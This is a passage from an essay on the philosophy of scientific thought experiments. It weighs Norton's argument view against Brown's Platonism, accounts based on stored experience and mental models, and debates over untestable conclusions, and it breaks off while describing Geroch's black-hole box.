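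Even so, Stevin had to count the spheres and subtract the hanging ones to get the 2-to-1 law from the loop. Direct insight could supply at most the premise that the loop stays still, so the law would still depend on an argument.

The comparison with mathematics is also weak. Grundmann points out that people can see some light waves but not ultraviolet light, which also consists of light waves. Similarly, being able to perceive some abstract things does not mean being able to perceive them all. Mathematical facts also could not have been otherwise, so if a method gives true beliefs about them, there is no risk that the facts will change and make those beliefs false. On Brown's account, laws could have been otherwise, so a thinker has to know which of the many possible sets of laws holds in this world, and it is hard to see how she could find that out without observing it.

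A Platonist could answer that the laws of nature are necessary, as some philosophers believe. But we can easily conceive of light travelling twice as fast as it does, so she would have to deny that what we can conceive is a good guide to what is possible. That would be an awkward position for someone who trusts thought experiments. She would have to claim that the insight which reveals laws is a different ability from ordinary conceiving, and a better one.

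### How could anyone check an insight?

Norton's most serious objection is that nobody can tell when this kind of perception is working. People quickly learn when their ordinary senses work well and when they fail. Covering one eye makes distances harder to judge, dim light makes it harder to see, and a breeze from the right direction makes it easier to smell something. The perception of laws has no comparable signs. If two people each claim to perceive a law and the laws conflict, then under Brown's theory they have no way to find out who is mistaken.

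In reply, Brown accepts that intuition can be wrong, and he compares its errors with ordinary illusions. Mathematicians once found it obvious that every property defines a set. Bertrand Russell then showed that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves would have to both be and not be a member of itself. Gödel thought such paradoxes were no more of a problem for mathematics than illusions are for physics. Brown also points out that people gained knowledge by looking at things long before anyone understood how vision works, so he does not need to explain how we perceive laws before claiming that we do.

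Norton accepts the point about vision, but he is right that it does not answer his objection. People in ancient Greece knew nothing about the retina, but they could check who a distant figure was by walking closer. Mathematical intuition can also be checked, as Russell did by deriving a contradiction from a principle that had seemed obvious. The natural way to check an insight into a law of nature is to do an experiment, which may be impossible when the thought experiment is unperformable. The other way is to look for a bad premise or a bad inference, which is Norton's method.

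Since Brown claims direct insight in only a few cases, he can use Norton's method for the rest. But this raises a question that Grundmann also presses: if people can perceive laws of nature, why do they perceive so few? Physicists have had to use experiments to discover almost all the laws they know.

### Can an argument be fitted to any case?

Bishop (1999), in *Why Thought Experiments Are Not Arguments*, challenges Norton's view with Einstein's box of light, a thought experiment meant to get around the uncertainty relation for energy and time. Einstein and Bohr disagreed about what would happen, so they reconstructed the thought experiment as two different arguments. If there were two arguments but only one thought experiment, the thought experiment cannot be identical with either argument.

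Norton replies that there were two thought experiments. Einstein's took place in a world where gravity has no effect on clocks, and Bohr's in a world where it does. If we ignore this difference and count one thought experiment, we can also ignore the corresponding difference in premises and count one argument. Einstein and Bohr could still disagree if there were two thought experiments, because they started from the same scenario and disagreed about its result. Two accountants who add up the same bills in different ways can likewise disagree about how much money is owed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that two people with two thought experiments would seem to be talking past each other, but whether to count one or two here is mostly a choice of words. Bishop's objection also counts only against the claim that thought experiments *are* arguments. Norton could give up that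 claim and still maintain that an argument has to justify the conclusion.

Norton's other evidence is that he has been able to reconstruct every thought experiment he has tried as an argument. Brown questions how much this shows. We usually judge which of two people is bigger by looking at them. If someone counted the molecules in their bodies and always got the same answer, it would not follow that we had been counting molecules all along. This is a good objection to Norton's claim about psychology but a weaker one to his claim about justification, because a molecule count could still be better evidence than looking.

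Brown also looks for thought experiments that resist reconstruction, and offers a picture that proves

1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n²/2 + n/2.

The picture is a staircase of small squares, with one square in the first column, two in the second and so on up to n. The usual written proof shows that if the formula holds for one number, it also holds for the next. When Brown asks audiences of mathematicians whether they see that proof in the picture, about half say they do. But a simpler argument follows the picture closely. A diagonal line cuts the staircase into a triangle with an area of n²/2 and n leftover half-squares. For n = 4 this gives 8 + 2 = 10. Since Norton accepts informal arguments, the example does little to weaken his view.

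The mathematician Christopher Freiling offers a harder example. The *continuum hypothesis* concerns how many numbers there are between 0 and 1, and the standard axioms of set theory can neither prove nor refute it. If it is true, those numbers could in principle be arranged in a new order in which each has only countably many before it (no more than there are whole numbers). Freiling imagines throwing two darts at random at the line from 0 to 1. Wherever one dart lands, the chance that the other hits one of the countably many earlier numbers is zero. Yet unless both darts hit the same number, one dart's number must come before the other's. An event with zero chance would then happen on almost every pair of throws, so Freiling concluded that the hypothesis is false.

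Brown argues that the dart disproof of the continuum hypothesis cannot be a deduction from accepted mathematics, since the accepted axioms do not settle the question, and that it feels too tight to be an inductive argument. He therefore suspects that it includes an intuition, perhaps about the randomness of the darts. Norton answers that the story brings in extra premises about darts and chance, and that an argument may use them. He also thinks the disproof fails. The usual mathematical objection is that the chance is zero only once we fix where one of the darts lands. If the hypothesis is true, ordinary probability theory assigns no probability, not even zero, to the event that the first dart comes earlier than the second. Since most mathematicians reject the disproof, it is not a good example of knowledge from intuition.

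Norton's replies are effective, but they make his view hard to refute. He calls reconstruction a stringent test because a single thought experiment that nobody could turn into an argument would refute his view. But nearly any thought experiment will pass if he may use informal reasoning and add unstated premises. Even an insight of Brown's kind could appear as a premise, such as "the loop stays still". A better test is whether the thinker had good reason to accept the premises before someone needed them for the reconstruction. Stevin's proof does well on this test because he gave the argument himself, as a theorem with a supposition, a proof and corollaries.

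Norton's position remains the more popular starting point, and even Brown accepts that he bears the burden of proof himself. In 2026 Ajmani and colleagues adopted the argument view for their research on how people use computers. This was an easy choice for them because they use thought experiments to work out the implications of concepts, not to discover laws of nature.

Stuart (2016) argues in *Norton and the logic of thought experiments* that, by Norton's own empiricist standards, logical form never justifies a thought experiment in any deep sense. Reasoning from a series to its limit gives the right answer for Stevin's prism but the wrong one for the helicopter's rotor, because of the physics of friction and air. Norton argues elsewhere that inductive inferences get their strength from facts about their subject rather than from a universal form. This is hard to reconcile with his idea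 that good thought experiments share a mark that a reader can find in the written account alone.

The claim about justification can hold without that idea. Stevin's argument is good because its form connects his law to a premise about heavy bodies, and the premise is true. Centuries of failed attempts to build self-turning wheels now strongly support that premise. Stevin had much less of this evidence, and in the proof he gives no reason for the premise beyond calling the alternative absurd.

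## Can stored experience, mental models or imagined manipulation supply the justification?

In *The Science of Mechanics*, Mach attributed Stevin's certainty that his loop of spheres would not start rolling to "instinctive knowledge". From infancy, people watch heavy things fall, hang, roll and settle, and these experiences leave them with expectations that nobody has put into words. A loop that started rolling would conflict with those expectations.

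Mach thought instinctive knowledge was better at ruling things out than at predicting what would happen. He suggested that it feels authoritative because we don't remember having any part in forming it, so it doesn't seem like one of our own opinions. His view falls somewhere between Norton's argument view and Brown's direct insight. Mach traces the justification to experience, as Norton does, but he does not require the thinker to have held any belief about perpetual motion before she pictured the loop. If he is right, Brown may be mistaking stored experience for the perception of a law.

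Mach gave an example of instinctive knowledge being wrong. In 1820 Ørsted, who had introduced the term "thought experiment" nine years earlier, ran a current through a wire above a compass needle and parallel to it. The arrangement looks the same on the left as on the right, so the needle seems to have no reason to turn either way, but it did turn. A sense of symmetry that works very well for scales and levers failed for electric currents, which hardly anyone had experience with.

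Mach accepted that a thought experiment can have a result so definite that its author, "rightly or wrongly", sees no need for a physical test. Buzzoni (2025), in *Thought experiments, computer simulations, and real world experiments in scientific knowledge*, quotes his view that in other cases, the less certain the result, the more it pushes the thinker towards a physical experiment as its "natural continuation". So Mach sets no fixed limit on how far a scenario may depart from what anyone could do. A frictionless prism is acceptable because everyone has handled fairly slippery things, but the less relevant experience people have, the more they need a physical experiment.

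### Kuhn and the meaning of "faster"

Kuhn had asked how familiar data could lead to new knowledge of nature, and he gave his answer in a 1964 essay. He started with the psychologist Jean Piaget's experiments on children. Kuhn recalls in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that he came across them through a chance footnote.

Piaget showed children a red and a blue toy car moving in a straight line. In one run the red car left later and caught up with the blue one at the finish. When Piaget asked which had gone faster, children of a certain age typically chose the blue car, which had been in front the whole way. But the same children called a car faster when they could see it moving more quickly, and by that test the red car was faster. The car that looks faster usually gets there first too, so a child can use both tests for years without noticing that they differ.

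Kuhn found an adult version in Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632. One ball falls straight down while another slides from the same height down a frictionless slope. If the drop is 5 metres, the slope is 10 metres long and gravity is rounded to 10 metres per second squared, the falling ball takes 1 second and the sliding ball takes 2, so the falling ball seems faster. But both average 5 metres per second, and both reach the bottom at 10 metres per second. Defining the faster ball as the one that covers the same distance in less time doesn't resolve the conflict. The sliding ball takes 1.41 seconds over its first 5 metres and 0.59 seconds over its last 5, so by this test it is both slower and faster than the falling ball.

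Physicists now avoid the difficulty by distinguishing average speed from speed at an instant, which Aristotle's followers treated as one concept. Kuhn denied that the older concept contradicts itself the way "square circle" does. If everything moved at a constant speed, the tests for "faster" would always agree. They conflict only because real bodies speed up and slow down, as people already knew. A thinker who discovers the conflict therefore learns something about both her concept and the world.

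Rachel Cooper's *Thought Experiments* (2005) describes Kuhn's account as based on memory. In this account, scientists see things that don't fit their theory, ignore them and half forget them, until a thought experiment reminds them. Cooper objects that nobody can remember what they have never seen, such as a light wave from the point of view of someone running beside it. Kuhn partly anticipated this objection by allowing scenarios that could never occur in nature, provided that the thinker had already experienced, however dimly, the conflict they reveal. Even so, Einstein's imagined chase after a light beam is hard to explain this way, because he was sixteen and unlikely to have already run into trouble with the speed of light.

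### Models and images

In *Why Do Thought Experiments Work?*, Nersessian (1991) starts from the central role of thought experiments in major conceptual changes in science. She argues that they work because a reader turns the story into a mental model and runs it. A mental model, as the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird uses the term, represents a situation by having a similar structure, somewhat as a seating plan does. Cooper gives an example of reasoning that seems to work this way. Most people can see that a square peg won't go through a round hole of the same width, and they don't first work out that the peg's diagonal is 1.41 times its side.

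There is good evidence that people sometimes reason by running something like a model. Hegarty's *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation* describes an experiment in which people judged whether a knob on one gear would meet a groove on another once both gears had turned. The time they took to answer increased in direct proportion to how far the gears had to turn, as if they were rotating the gears in their heads.

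But people work out a machine's motion link by link, which is not much like watching a film. Hegarty asked people which way the pulleys in a system would turn when someone pulled the rope. In a real system all the pulleys start to move together, but people took longest over the pulley farthest along the rope, and while judging one pulley they looked only at the parts that came before it. Working link by link may explain how a thought experiment can go wrong even when every step seems right. Einstein's 1911 calculation of the bending of light was correct for each small chest along the ray, but he was wrong about how the chests fit together.

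Cooper argues that Nersessian's mental models behave only as things do in the real world, so they can't represent scenarios with different laws of nature. Buzzoni's objection is more basic. He argues that we can't manipulate a mental model as we manipulate a gear, so "manipulation" is only a metaphor here, and the theory still has to explain how the model comes to represent the world. Explaining this is the main difficulty for anyone who wants mental models to provide justification, since a false model can run as smoothly as a true one.

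Gendler (2004) relies on images and makes fewer assumptions about how the mind produces them. She asks readers to imagine a neighbour's living room without its furniture and judge whether four elephants would fit comfortably inside. People can answer by picturing the elephants in the room, without any premise about an elephant's volume. Gendler calls a belief formed this way quasi-observational. The image prompts the belief directly, much as looking would, and she holds that such beliefs can be new and reliable.

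Norton could still write down "four elephants would not fit" as a premise, but the thinker had no reason to accept it until she pictured the room. On Gendler's view, the justification depends on whether people are good at judging whether things will fit, even if nobody will ever bring in the elephants. People have had a lifetime of practice with large objects and small rooms.

### Tilting a glass with closed eyes

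A narrow glass and a wide glass are equally tall and hold water to the same level. If someone tilts them, will the water reach both rims at the same angle? Schwartz and Black (1999), in *Inferences through imagined actions*, used this question in five experiments.

The wide glass spills first. In a straight-sided glass of height H and radius r, with water up to a height h, the water reaches the rim at an angle θ given by

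tan θ = (H − h)/r,

as long as the glass is at least half full. For glasses 12 centimetres tall with 9 centimetres of water, a narrow glass 6 centimetres across spills at 45 degrees, and a wide one 9 centimetres across spills at about 34.

Schwartz recalls in *Coordinating Actions and Models* that nearly everyone answered incorrectly. But when people closed their eyes, held each glass in turn and tilted it until they imagined the water touching the rim, nearly everyone tilted the narrow glass farther, even though there was no water in it. They do not seem to have taken the angle from an accurate mental image, because Hegarty reports that almost all of them adjusted the glass when they opened their eyes and could do so.

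Schwartz (1997), in *Representational Permeability and Physical Imagery*, found that the order of the two tasks mattered. People who tilted the glasses first did so correctly but still answered the question wrongly afterwards. People who answered first also got the question wrong, and then tilted the glasses wrongly too. So a false belief about the result can spoil the imagining, which is worrying for thought experiments because the people who devise them usually have a theory to defend.

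When people imagined molasses in place of water, they tilted the glass farther, although they said afterwards that the two liquids should need the same tilt. Both responses are reasonable, because they answer slightly different questions. Molasses flows slowly, so the glass will have turned farther by the time the molasses reaches the rim, unless someone tilts it very slowly.

These results support Gendler's and Nersessian's psychological claims. Someone who believes that both glasses spill at the same angle can hardly have used that belief to tilt them differently. Lombrozo makes the general point in *Learning by Thinking in Science and in Everyday Life* that people can restate such episodes as arguments but do not experience them as arguments. *Learning Through Simulation* defends the stronger view that such learning is neither inference nor observation.

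The experiments are less of a problem for Norton's claim about justification. People who tilted first had two conflicting answers, one from their hands and one from explicit reasoning, and they gave the wrong one. The feel of the tilting gave them no reason to prefer the answer from their hands. To find out which answer to trust, they would have needed real water or the formula. A defender of Gendler can reply that a reliable process justifies a belief even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable, as eyesight presumably does for a small child. But this reply is much less help to a physicist who has to convince a colleague who imagines the situation differently.

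### Cooper's chain of questions

Cooper's account doesn't depend on any theory of how the mind works. The model can be a set of sentences, a mental picture or some plasticine figures. The thinker changes one part of her view of the world and then answers a chain of "what if" questions about the consequences, using the same kinds of reasoning as someone choosing a holiday. But the thinker has to be stricter than a daydreamer. Someone who daydreams of being prime minister can simply decree longer university vacations, but in a thought experiment she would have to accept that courses must get shorter or degrees must take longer, and that the cost per student might rise.

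The thinker concludes that the situation is possible if the answers fit together into a consistent model, and impossible if they can't be made to fit. The kind of possibility depends on which laws she kept. She may break any law of nature, but then she can conclude only that the situation is logically possible. She may also ignore consequences that don't bear on her question. Cooper remarks that someone trying to run at the speed of light would burn up their shoes long before reaching it, but that this is irrelevant to what the light would look like.

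This makes Cooper's account the most permissive of these, but a consistent model shows only what could be so. For example, a world in which gravitational and inertial mass are not proportional is consistent, but it isn't ours. Cooper says we learn about the actual world by elimination. In Galileo's case, contradictions rule out every option except all bodies falling at the same rate, but only once he has assumed that only weight could affect the rate.

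Cooper thinks thought experiments can fail because the thinker misjudges whether the model is consistent or can't answer the questions. Bernard Williams imagined people who split like amoebas, and Cooper asks how they would do it. If they split down the middle, each half has one leg and falls over, and its organs fall out. If they split into two small but complete people, they must first grow an extra head and extra limbs. A philosopher who stipulates that everything goes smoothly is doing what a daydreamer does.

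Cooper defends thought experiments with altered laws of nature by comparing them with computer simulations. Physicists use simulations to find out how the universe would develop if the gravitational constant G were different. She argues that anyone who rejects such thought experiments has to explain why those simulations deserve more trust.

One difference is that a computer user has to be explicit. Suppose the gravitational constant G doubled. The speed at which Newton's cannonball circles the Earth is √(GM/R), where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, so it would rise from 7.9 to about 11.2 kilometres per second if R stayed the same. But stronger gravity would also compress the Earth and make R smaller. A programmer has to decide whether to hold R fixed or calculate it, while someone imagining the cannonball may never notice the choice. Cooper's comparison is still fair, because she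 claims only that a person with a clear grasp of the relevant laws should be as reliable as a simulation in simple cases.

### Buzzoni and Arcangeli on simulations and real experiments

Buzzoni compares all three methods and finds no procedural feature unique to one of them. All three, for example, use Mach's method of variation. Some philosophers have proposed that thought experiments are transparent while simulations are opaque, because nobody can see why they produce the output they do. Buzzoni replies that a very simple simulation can be easier to follow than many thought experiments, and that people have long disagreed about how to interpret Galileo's stones and Maxwell's demon.

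For Buzzoni, causal interaction between the experimenter's body and apparatus and the thing under study distinguishes a real experiment from a thought experiment. A computer simulation falls between the two. Once started, the machine goes through physical steps on its own, but someone simulating a hurricane is studying the hurricane, not the computer. Buzzoni borrows Kant's example of a hundred thalers (silver coins). A hundred real thalers contain no more coins than a hundred imagined ones, but only the real ones make their owner richer. Similarly, a thought experiment can have exactly the same design as a real experiment and lack only the contact with nature.

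He concludes that every empirical thought experiment must correspond to a real one that someone could in principle carry out. Suppose I see someone put two coins and then two more into an empty money box, which falls into a deep lake. I know that the box contains four coins, although nobody will ever count them. But my conclusion is no more certain than the knowledge I started with, so if I learn that the person was a conjurer, only opening the box can settle my doubts.

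The example is persuasive about where the certainty comes from, but it doesn't show that every scenario has to be realizable. Maxwell's demon is a counterexample if El Skaf is right that Maxwell's argument works whether or not anything could do the sorting. Buzzoni could interpret "in principle" broadly enough to cover the demon, but then the requirement would exclude very little.

Arcangeli objects to ranking real experiments above other kinds of experiment by default. She argues that if we judge thought experiments only by the standards of real ones, we notice only what they lack and treat them as a makeshift substitute for when no laboratory is available. Real experiments often study a stand-in too. In one of her examples, a researcher investigates jets of gas near a black hole by sending shock waves through gas bubbles in a tank of fluid. The tank is real, but the researcher still needs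 an argument that it resembles the surroundings of a black hole. A colleague who simulates the jets on a computer needs a similar argument.

Cooper describes a case where a real experiment would be worse than a thought experiment. She imagines a torturer's victim who can end the pain by pressing a button that sets off a nuclear explosion and kills everyone. Many people would press it. But a calm person thinking about the case is a better judge of what the victim *ought* to do than a person in agony.

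Nersessian and two colleagues predicted in 2013 that computational models would largely replace thought experiments, especially in the study of complex systems. Arcangeli replies that they overlook what imagination adds to a mental model. A model of a cat represents the cat's shape and colour, while imagining a cat resembles the experience of seeing one. Imagining therefore puts the thinker in the position of an observer. It also lets every reader repeat a thought experiment from the written account, without equipment.

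Thought experiments are easy to repeat, but agreement among the people who repeat them may show only that they share a mistake. A second laboratory may have different instruments with different faults, whereas a thousand readers all rely on minds that work in much the same way. Arcangeli is right that real experiments are not the best source of evidence for every question. But for a question about how fluids behave, observing a real tank of fluid can reveal something that was not already in anyone's experience or theory, which imagining one cannot do.

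### Outside familiar conditions

Schwartz also asked people to hold the glass sideways, imagine that it was upright, and tilt it until the imagined water reached the rim. They could form a good image of the water before they moved, but it broke down once they began to tilt. When the task went against real gravity, their tilts were very inaccurate, and they kept imagining that the water was pouring out. Their skill seems to depend on real gravity, which they couldn't replace with imagined gravity.

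The result suggests a serious objection to all accounts that rely on stored experience or mental models. If our imagination fails when gravity is merely turned on its side, we have little reason to trust it about frictionless planes, single molecules or an empty universe. It can also fail under everyday conditions. *Understanding the surface orientation of liquids* reports experiments on how people judge the surface of water, which stays level when its container tilts. Most people went wrong when the researchers led them to judge the surface relative to the container, but answers were accurate when people were led to judge it relative to the surroundings.

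Mach and Sorensen both appeal to evolution. Ancestors who sensed correctly that a lion can jump ten feet but not a hundred were more likely to survive, so we have probably inherited a fairly good sense of what is possible. Cooper cites James Maffie's reply that it made no difference to anyone's survival whether the lion's limit was a necessary truth, a law of nature or an accident. The appeal to evolution also makes the objection stronger for physics, since no ancestor's survival depended on a correct view of what happens near the speed of light.

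Gooding (1992), in *What is Experimental about Thought Experiments?*, offers a more useful reply. He argues that strange scenarios persuade us because they consist of familiar parts, and that much of that familiarity comes from having a body. His example is a demonstration by the engineer Benjamin Baker, who was designing a bridge over the Firth of Forth soon after the nearby Tay Bridge had collapsed. Two men sat on chairs with arms stretched out, each hand gripping a rod that ran up from the base of the chair. Piles of bricks hung from the outer rods, and the inner rods held up a seat with a third man on it. Anyone who has carried heavy bags can feel how the bricks support the man in the middle.

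Einstein's chest works similarly. Nobody has stood in a chest far from every star, but most people have felt a floor push up against their feet, and that feeling doesn't depend on distance from the stars. However, familiar parts can behave differently in a new setting. Knowing how a door with a spring works doesn't tell us how a trapdoor behaves when it is so light that the heat of its surroundings makes it flap.

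Another reply is to use an explicit law where the image is likely to fail. The formula for the tilting glass does not contain the strength of gravity, so the narrow glass must tilt to 45 degrees on the Moon as well. If gravity pulled sideways, the same formula would give the angle between the glass and the new vertical. People can work this out even though they can't picture it. Cooper recommends explicit laws because a thinker can check whether a stated law applies to the scenario, which is very hard to do with a feeling. But a conclusion derived from a formula is justified by an argument, as Norton says it should be.

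When a thought experiment describes an ideal limit, experience may still come close to it. Galileo imagined a ball that rolls down one side of a smooth valley and up the other until it regains its original height. If it starts 1 metre up, it rolls 2 metres along a far side that rises 1 metre for every 2 metres of its length, 10 metres if the rise is 1 in 10, and 100 metres if it is 1 in 100. On a level surface it never regains its height, so it never stops. Cooper points out that this reasoning is much like extending a line on a graph beyond the measured points, which scientists do all the time. The series of slopes approaches the imagined case, unlike the series for d'Alembert's ball.

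A destructive thought experiment may need no experience of the scenario. In the chase after the light beam, the existing theories supply the answers, so it doesn't matter whether we can reliably imagine what happens at such speeds.

None of these replies works for Newton's two spheres in an otherwise empty universe. A cord under tension is familiar, but the missing stars are not an irrelevant detail like the distance in Einstein's chest, because the dispute is about whether surrounding matter has anything to do with the tension. Nobody can approach the case by removing the stars a few at a time, there was no agreed law to apply, and Newton could not let an opponent's theory supply the answers. Mach trusted instinctive knowledge about Stevin's chain but not about the spheres, and his own account of where such knowledge comes from gives him a good reason for the difference.

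## Should a conclusion that can never be tested be believed?

Mach gave good reasons to doubt Newton's claim about two spheres in an empty universe, but nobody can check which of them was right. Atkinson has a low opinion of thought experiments whose conclusions can't be checked. He thinks one that leads to neither theorizing nor a real experiment is generally worth much less than one that leads to either.

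He supports this with three examples. He criticizes Galileo's argument about falling bodies, but praises the 1935 argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen because it led to the Bell tests. He thinks string theory, which describes particles as vibrations of tiny strings, has some properties of the least successful thought experiments, even though the people who work on it regard it as physics.

Strings are usually assumed to be so small that studying them directly would take about a thousand trillion times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The MICROSCOPE satellite found no sign of a weak extra force, but that rules out only some versions of string theory. Hedrich, in *The Internal and External Problems of String Theory*, fears that without any observations to check it, the theory will end up as "mathematically inspired metaphysics of nature".

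These examples are better evidence about which thought experiments are useful than about which conclusions to believe. The 1935 argument was very useful even though it had a false premise. Atkinson's thesis would not have helped a physicist in 1950 decide whether to accept the argument, because it had not yet led to any experiment.

Andler replies in *The advantages of theft over honest toil* that Atkinson is trying to settle two questions at once: whether a thought experiment can be conclusive by itself, and whether a theory that nobody can concretely test can belong to science. Most people treat these questions as largely independent, which seems right. Someone can find Stevin's argument about the chain conclusive and still doubt that string theory is physics. String theory is also a large body of mathematics, not an imagined situation followed through to a result, so we can learn little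 about thought experiments from its problems.

Andler also rejects the sharp line that Atkinson draws between concepts and experience. He appeals to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who held that observations test our beliefs as a connected whole. If so, tested beliefs can support a conclusion even when nobody can test it separately. For example, space is expanding so fast that light leaving the most distant known galaxies today will never reach us. No observation will ever show whether any of their stars are shining today, but it would be very odd to doubt that some are. The laws that describe nearby stars have passed many tests, and we have no reason to think they fail there.

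Mistakes can also be found without experiments. Stöltzner (2001), in *The Dynamics of Thought Experiments*, points out that getting from the 1935 argument to the Bell tests took a long time and needed new mathematics as well as new technology. One obstacle was a proof that John von Neumann published in 1932, which Stöltzner counts as a mathematical thought experiment. It seemed to show that no theory could match quantum theory's predictions by giving particles definite values for every quantity. Bell found the error, without an experiment, in von Neumann's assumption that the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. Quantum theory's averages obey this rule, but definite values need not. For example, in suitable units, an electron's spin along either of two perpendicular directions is +1 or −1. Measuring the sum of the two takes a different setting of the instrument and gives +1.41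 or −1.41, which cannot be the sum of two values that are each +1 or −1.

### When intuitions conflict

Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg have proposed two marks of a poor thought experiment, and *On poor and not so poor thought experiments* (Peijnenburg and Atkinson, 2007) defends them against a critic. A poor thought experiment triggers conflicting intuitions, or it leads to a question-begging conclusion, one that nobody would accept without already holding the view in dispute. The two philosophers had argued earlier that most philosophical thought experiments are poor. Galileo's is not poor by these standards, and people could also check its destructive half. Stevin dropped two lead balls, one ten times heavier than the other, thirty feet onto a plank and heard a single thud.

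Two of Peijnenburg and Atkinson's examples of poor thought experiments are Mary, the colour scientist, and David Chalmers's zombie, a being physically identical to a person but with no conscious experience. Their critic Daniel Cohnitz thinks they have misunderstood what philosophers are arguing about, a complaint he first made in *When are Discussions of Thought Experiments Poor Ones?* (2004). According to him, everyone agrees that Mary learns something and that zombies are conceivable, and the dispute is about what follows. Peijnenburg and Atkinson answer that people who draw opposite conclusions from an intuition in fact disagree about the intuition itself. This answer is weak, because two doctors can agree that a patient has a fever and disagree about the cause. They could have replied instead that Cohnitz is wrong to say everyone agrees, because Dennett denies that Mary learns anything.

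Peijnenburg and Atkinson's example from physics comes from Einstein. Two balls of fluid float far apart from each other and from everything else, turning relative to each other about the line that joins them. An observer on either one sees the other turn, yet one is a perfect sphere and the other bulges at its equator. Newton would have said the bulging one is turning relative to absolute space. Einstein, following Mach, said in 1916 that distant matter must cause the bulge. Cohnitz sees nothing special here, since scientists often have rival explanations for the same result. Peijnenburg and Atkinson reply that these explanations are empty because nothing observable follows from either.

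Einstein tried to build Mach's idea into general relativity and later admitted that he had failed. But the idea isn't empty, since Mach and Newton would expect different results if someone rotated a massive ring around a bucket of still water.

Conflicting intuitions are a reason for caution when nothing else can settle the matter. Einstein and Bohr also had conflicting intuitions about the box of light, but a calculation from laws they both accepted settled the question. Nobody has a similar calculation to settle the conflict over zombies.

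### People who split, and planets under another law

Wilkes thought much the same was true of people who split like amoebas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she objected partly because such stories leave out the background. We know the usual conditions in which a stone falls, but almost nothing about a world where people divide. Does it happen to everyone, or only once in history? If a man who owes money splits, who has to pay? In a society where this happened every spring, people might not have our idea of "the same person", so our reaction to the story may be evidence only about people who don't split.

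Adding more detail does not fully answer her, because she thinks we can't tell which details are relevant. In physics, the laws help us tell. But she argues that persons are not a natural kind (a category that exists in nature, like gold), so there may be no answer, even in principle, about which details matter. She also points out that the laws about human beings are connected. Perception depends partly on language, for example, so a storyteller can't change one thing about people and assume the rest stays the same.

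She concludes that a legitimate thought experiment must not break the known laws of nature. Physicists would find this hard to accept, since they rely on frictionless planes and empty universes. They also change the laws on purpose. The encyclopedia's example is gravity that weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and its consequences for planets are easy to work out:

1. A planet with mass m and angular momentum L stays in a circle of radius r only if something pulls it inwards with a force of L²/mr³.
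2. Under the altered law, gravity supplies a force of K/r³, where K is a constant.
3. Both expressions change with distance in the same way, so if they are equal at one distance, they are equal at every distance.
4. Nothing then holds the planet at its own distance. A slight push inwards sends it spiralling into the star, and a slight push outwards sends it away for good.

Under the real inverse-square law of gravity, the force needed to hold a planet in a circular orbit grows faster than gravity as the planet moves inwards, so a planet pushed inwards would swing back out. Comparing this with what would happen under a different law helps explain why stable solar systems exist, although nobody can change the law of gravity to run the experiment.

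So the amoeba case goes wrong because it lacks a theory, not because it breaks a law of nature. The physicist changes one law, keeps the rest of mechanics, and calculates the answer. We have no comparable theory for working out what happens to debts, marriages or the word "I" when people divide. Wilkes has a good objection to stories that rely on a feeling about the result because a theory is missing, but her ban also covers many cases where a theory is available.

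### Evidence only for those who accept the assumptions

McAllister (1996), in *The Evidential Significance of Thought Experiment in Science*, goes further than Wilkes by arguing that no thought experiment is inherently evidence, even if it obeys every law of nature. It counts as evidence only where scientists have already accepted certain assumptions.

The assumption that mattered most in Galileo's time was that simple, regular "phenomena" lie behind the untidy events we see, and that the rest is "accident". A falling leaf shows the phenomenon of free fall plus the accidents of its shape and the wind. McAllister suggests that Galileo turned to thought experiments where he could not remove the accidents and real trials therefore kept giving conflicting results. In one, a stone is dropped from the mast of a moving ship, and Galileo said it would land at the foot of the mast. His Aristotelian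 opponents answered with reports of stones that had gone overboard. They wanted a science of what actually happens in nature, and an imaginary ship on a perfectly smooth sea had no place in it. McAllister thinks this was a principled position, and that parts of biology and geology still have a similar aim.

His history helps correct the idea that anyone who understands a thought experiment must accept it. However, he also says that scientists *stipulate* what counts as evidence in their field, which leaves no room for them to be wrong about it. He mentions astrology himself, and astrologers treat the positions of the planets as evidence about people's lives, but surely they are mistaken. His view also fits destructive thought experiments badly. If Aristotle's rule leads to a contradiction when combined with premises his followers accepted, those followers had a problem whether or not they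 believed in phenomena.

McAllister predicts that thought experiments will reveal nothing about sudden quantum events such as the decay of an atom, because two identical atoms can decay at different times without any difference in their causes, which leaves no way to separate phenomenon from accident. A 1977 thought experiment by Baidyanath Misra and George Sudarshan is an awkward case for him. According to quantum theory, the chance that an unstable system has changed grows at first with the square of the time, and each check that finds it unchanged restarts this growth from zero. If a single check at the end would find the system unchanged 75 per cent of the time, ten evenly spaced checks raise this to 97.5 per cent and a hundred raise it to 99.75. Constant observation would prevent the change altogether. In 1990 physicists in Colorado used repeated checks to slow a jump that they were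 driving in beryllium ions with radio waves. McAllister could still say, correctly, that none of this explains why one atom decays when it does.

Anyone who reasons about black holes needs assumptions of the kind he describes. General relativity, thermodynamics and quantum theory have each passed many tests, but in very different conditions, and the thinker has to assume they can be applied together.

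### Lowering a box towards a black hole

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can get out, and its boundary is called the event horizon. In 1971 the physicist John Wheeler asked his student Jacob Bekenstein what would happen if someone put a hot cup of tea next to a cold one, let them reach the same temperature, and dropped both into a black hole. The heat flow between the cups increases their total entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system look the same from outside. The second law of thermodynamics says that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases.

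In general relativity, a black hole that has settled down has only three distinguishing properties: its mass, electric charge and angular momentum. Physicists call this the no-hair theorem. Nobody outside can work out the tea's entropy from these properties, so the culprit seems to have committed what Bekenstein later called "the perfect crime".

Bekenstein proposed in 1972 that a black hole itself has entropy, proportional to the area of its horizon. Stephen Hawking had recently proved that, in classical general relativity, this area never shrinks, so it looked like a natural measure of entropy. Bekenstein then replaced the second law with a *generalized second law*, under which the entropy outside the black hole plus the black hole's own entropy never decreases.

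Robert Geroch had already described a harder case at a colloquium in Princeton in December 1971. El Skaf and Palacios (2022), in *What can we learn (and not learn) from thought experiments*, set out its steps. The energy of a mass m held still at a distance r from a black hole, as someone far away would reckon it, is mc²x, where

x = √(1 − r_s/r)

and r_s is the radius of the horizon. Far away x is 1, and at the horizon it is zero.

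1. Fill a box with hot radiation whose energy is mc². The walls are perfect mirrors, and the box and its rope weigh nothing.
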